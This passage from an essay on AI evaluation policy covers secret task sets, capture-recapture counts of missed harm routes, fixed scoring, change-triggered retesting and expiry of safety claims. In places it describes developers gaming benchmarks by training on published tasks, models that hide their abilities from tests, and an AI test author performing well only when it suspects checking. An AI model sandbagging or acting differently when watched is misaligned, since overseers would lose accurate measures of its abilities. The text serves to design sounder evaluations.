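The new tasks should be secret. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published a description of every task in HCAST, its main set of software tasks, sorted by how long people took. Many of the longer tasks were hacking contests, so a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on them. Publishing the tasks could also lower a score. The same post suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have failed every task that took people two to four hours because most of those tasks involved hacking, which laboratories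 were being careful about. That range had only six tasks, so failing all of them is compatible with a true success rate of up to 39 percent.

Keeping tasks secret prevents outsiders from checking them. A developer could publish each batch after retiring it, which would at least let people find faults in old results.

Independent authors can also help estimate how many routes to a harm everyone has missed. Suppose a human team lists 20 routes, an AI system lists 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The human team found half of the AI's routes, so if the two worked independently, it probably found about half of all routes, which suggests about 40 in total. The two lists cover 35, so around five are missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if the authors think alike, which is a good reason not to pair a model with its own successor. Two models from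 different companies would be better, and a model and a person would be better still.

Scoring has to stay fixed while the tasks change, or nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the model or the test. METR found that changes in its time-horizon estimates after the January extension came mainly from the new task suite and random noise, and only slightly from new testing infrastructure. A developer can separate these effects by rerunning a few older models on the new suite and keeping some old tasks in it. The developer should also set the pass mark before anyone runs the new tasks on a frontier model. If it later finds a fault in the scoring, it can publish the result under both the old and new rules.

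Changes to the system are a better trigger for a new test than the calendar. dprkay reads a current trend of about 29 AECI points a year from METR's graph. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, and six months of progress at that earlier rate would be about 7.6 points. A developer with a buffer of that size could run a full test whenever its best model had gained 4 points since the last one. That would mean a test about every three months at the earlier rate and about every seven weeks at the current one. If progress sped up again, the tests would come closer together without a change to the policy.

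An index alone isn't enough to decide when a system needs a new full test. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the index could level off while models continue to improve. The index could also miss an ability that comes from a new tool or permission. New weights, tools, permissions and scaffolds should therefore count as triggers too. The developer has to measure the total change since the last full test, or small changes could add up without ever triggering another.

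Expiry dates are still useful as a backstop, since outsiders can find better ways to use a model that hasn't changed. CSIS recommends that agencies buying frontier systems require both recurring tests and new tests after material changes in performance. More frequent testing uses up error budgets and test material faster, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to define "material change" so narrowly that its own changes don't count.

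### Checking the claims that have expired

Another year of data would help decide between METR and the sceptics. If Anthropic's acceleration was a one-off change in training, AECI should keep rising by about 29 points a year. If AI is now driving the pace and the pace doubles over the next year, the index would rise by about 42 points. After six months the two forecasts would differ by less than 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise when versions of what dprkay takes to be the same model differ by 1.6 or 1.7. Publishing the redacted evidence would help sooner, and Anthropic could do this once the evidence was no longer much use to competitors.

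Developers could also check how long their past claims stayed true by retesting each old model with the best scaffold available on the day its claim was due to expire. If 29 claims were meant to last three months and all of them did, the developer could be 95 percent confident that at most 10 percent of such claims fail early, assuming the claims were independent. If several had failed after six weeks, the developer would know that it had set its expiry dates too late. The record would have to include recent models, because expiry dates that were right in 2024 could be far too late now.

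An obvious way to evaluate AI-written tests is a blind contest against human-written ones. Researchers would collect models with known abilities, including some that hide them, and weaker models that lack those abilities. Human and AI authors would each write a test suite without seeing the models, and the researchers would count how often each suite told the two groups apart. If the AI suites did as well as the human ones, even on models from other companies, shared blind spots would be much less worrying. The contest would provide weaker evidence about an AI author with an interest in the result, because it could write good tests whenever it suspected that someone was checking.
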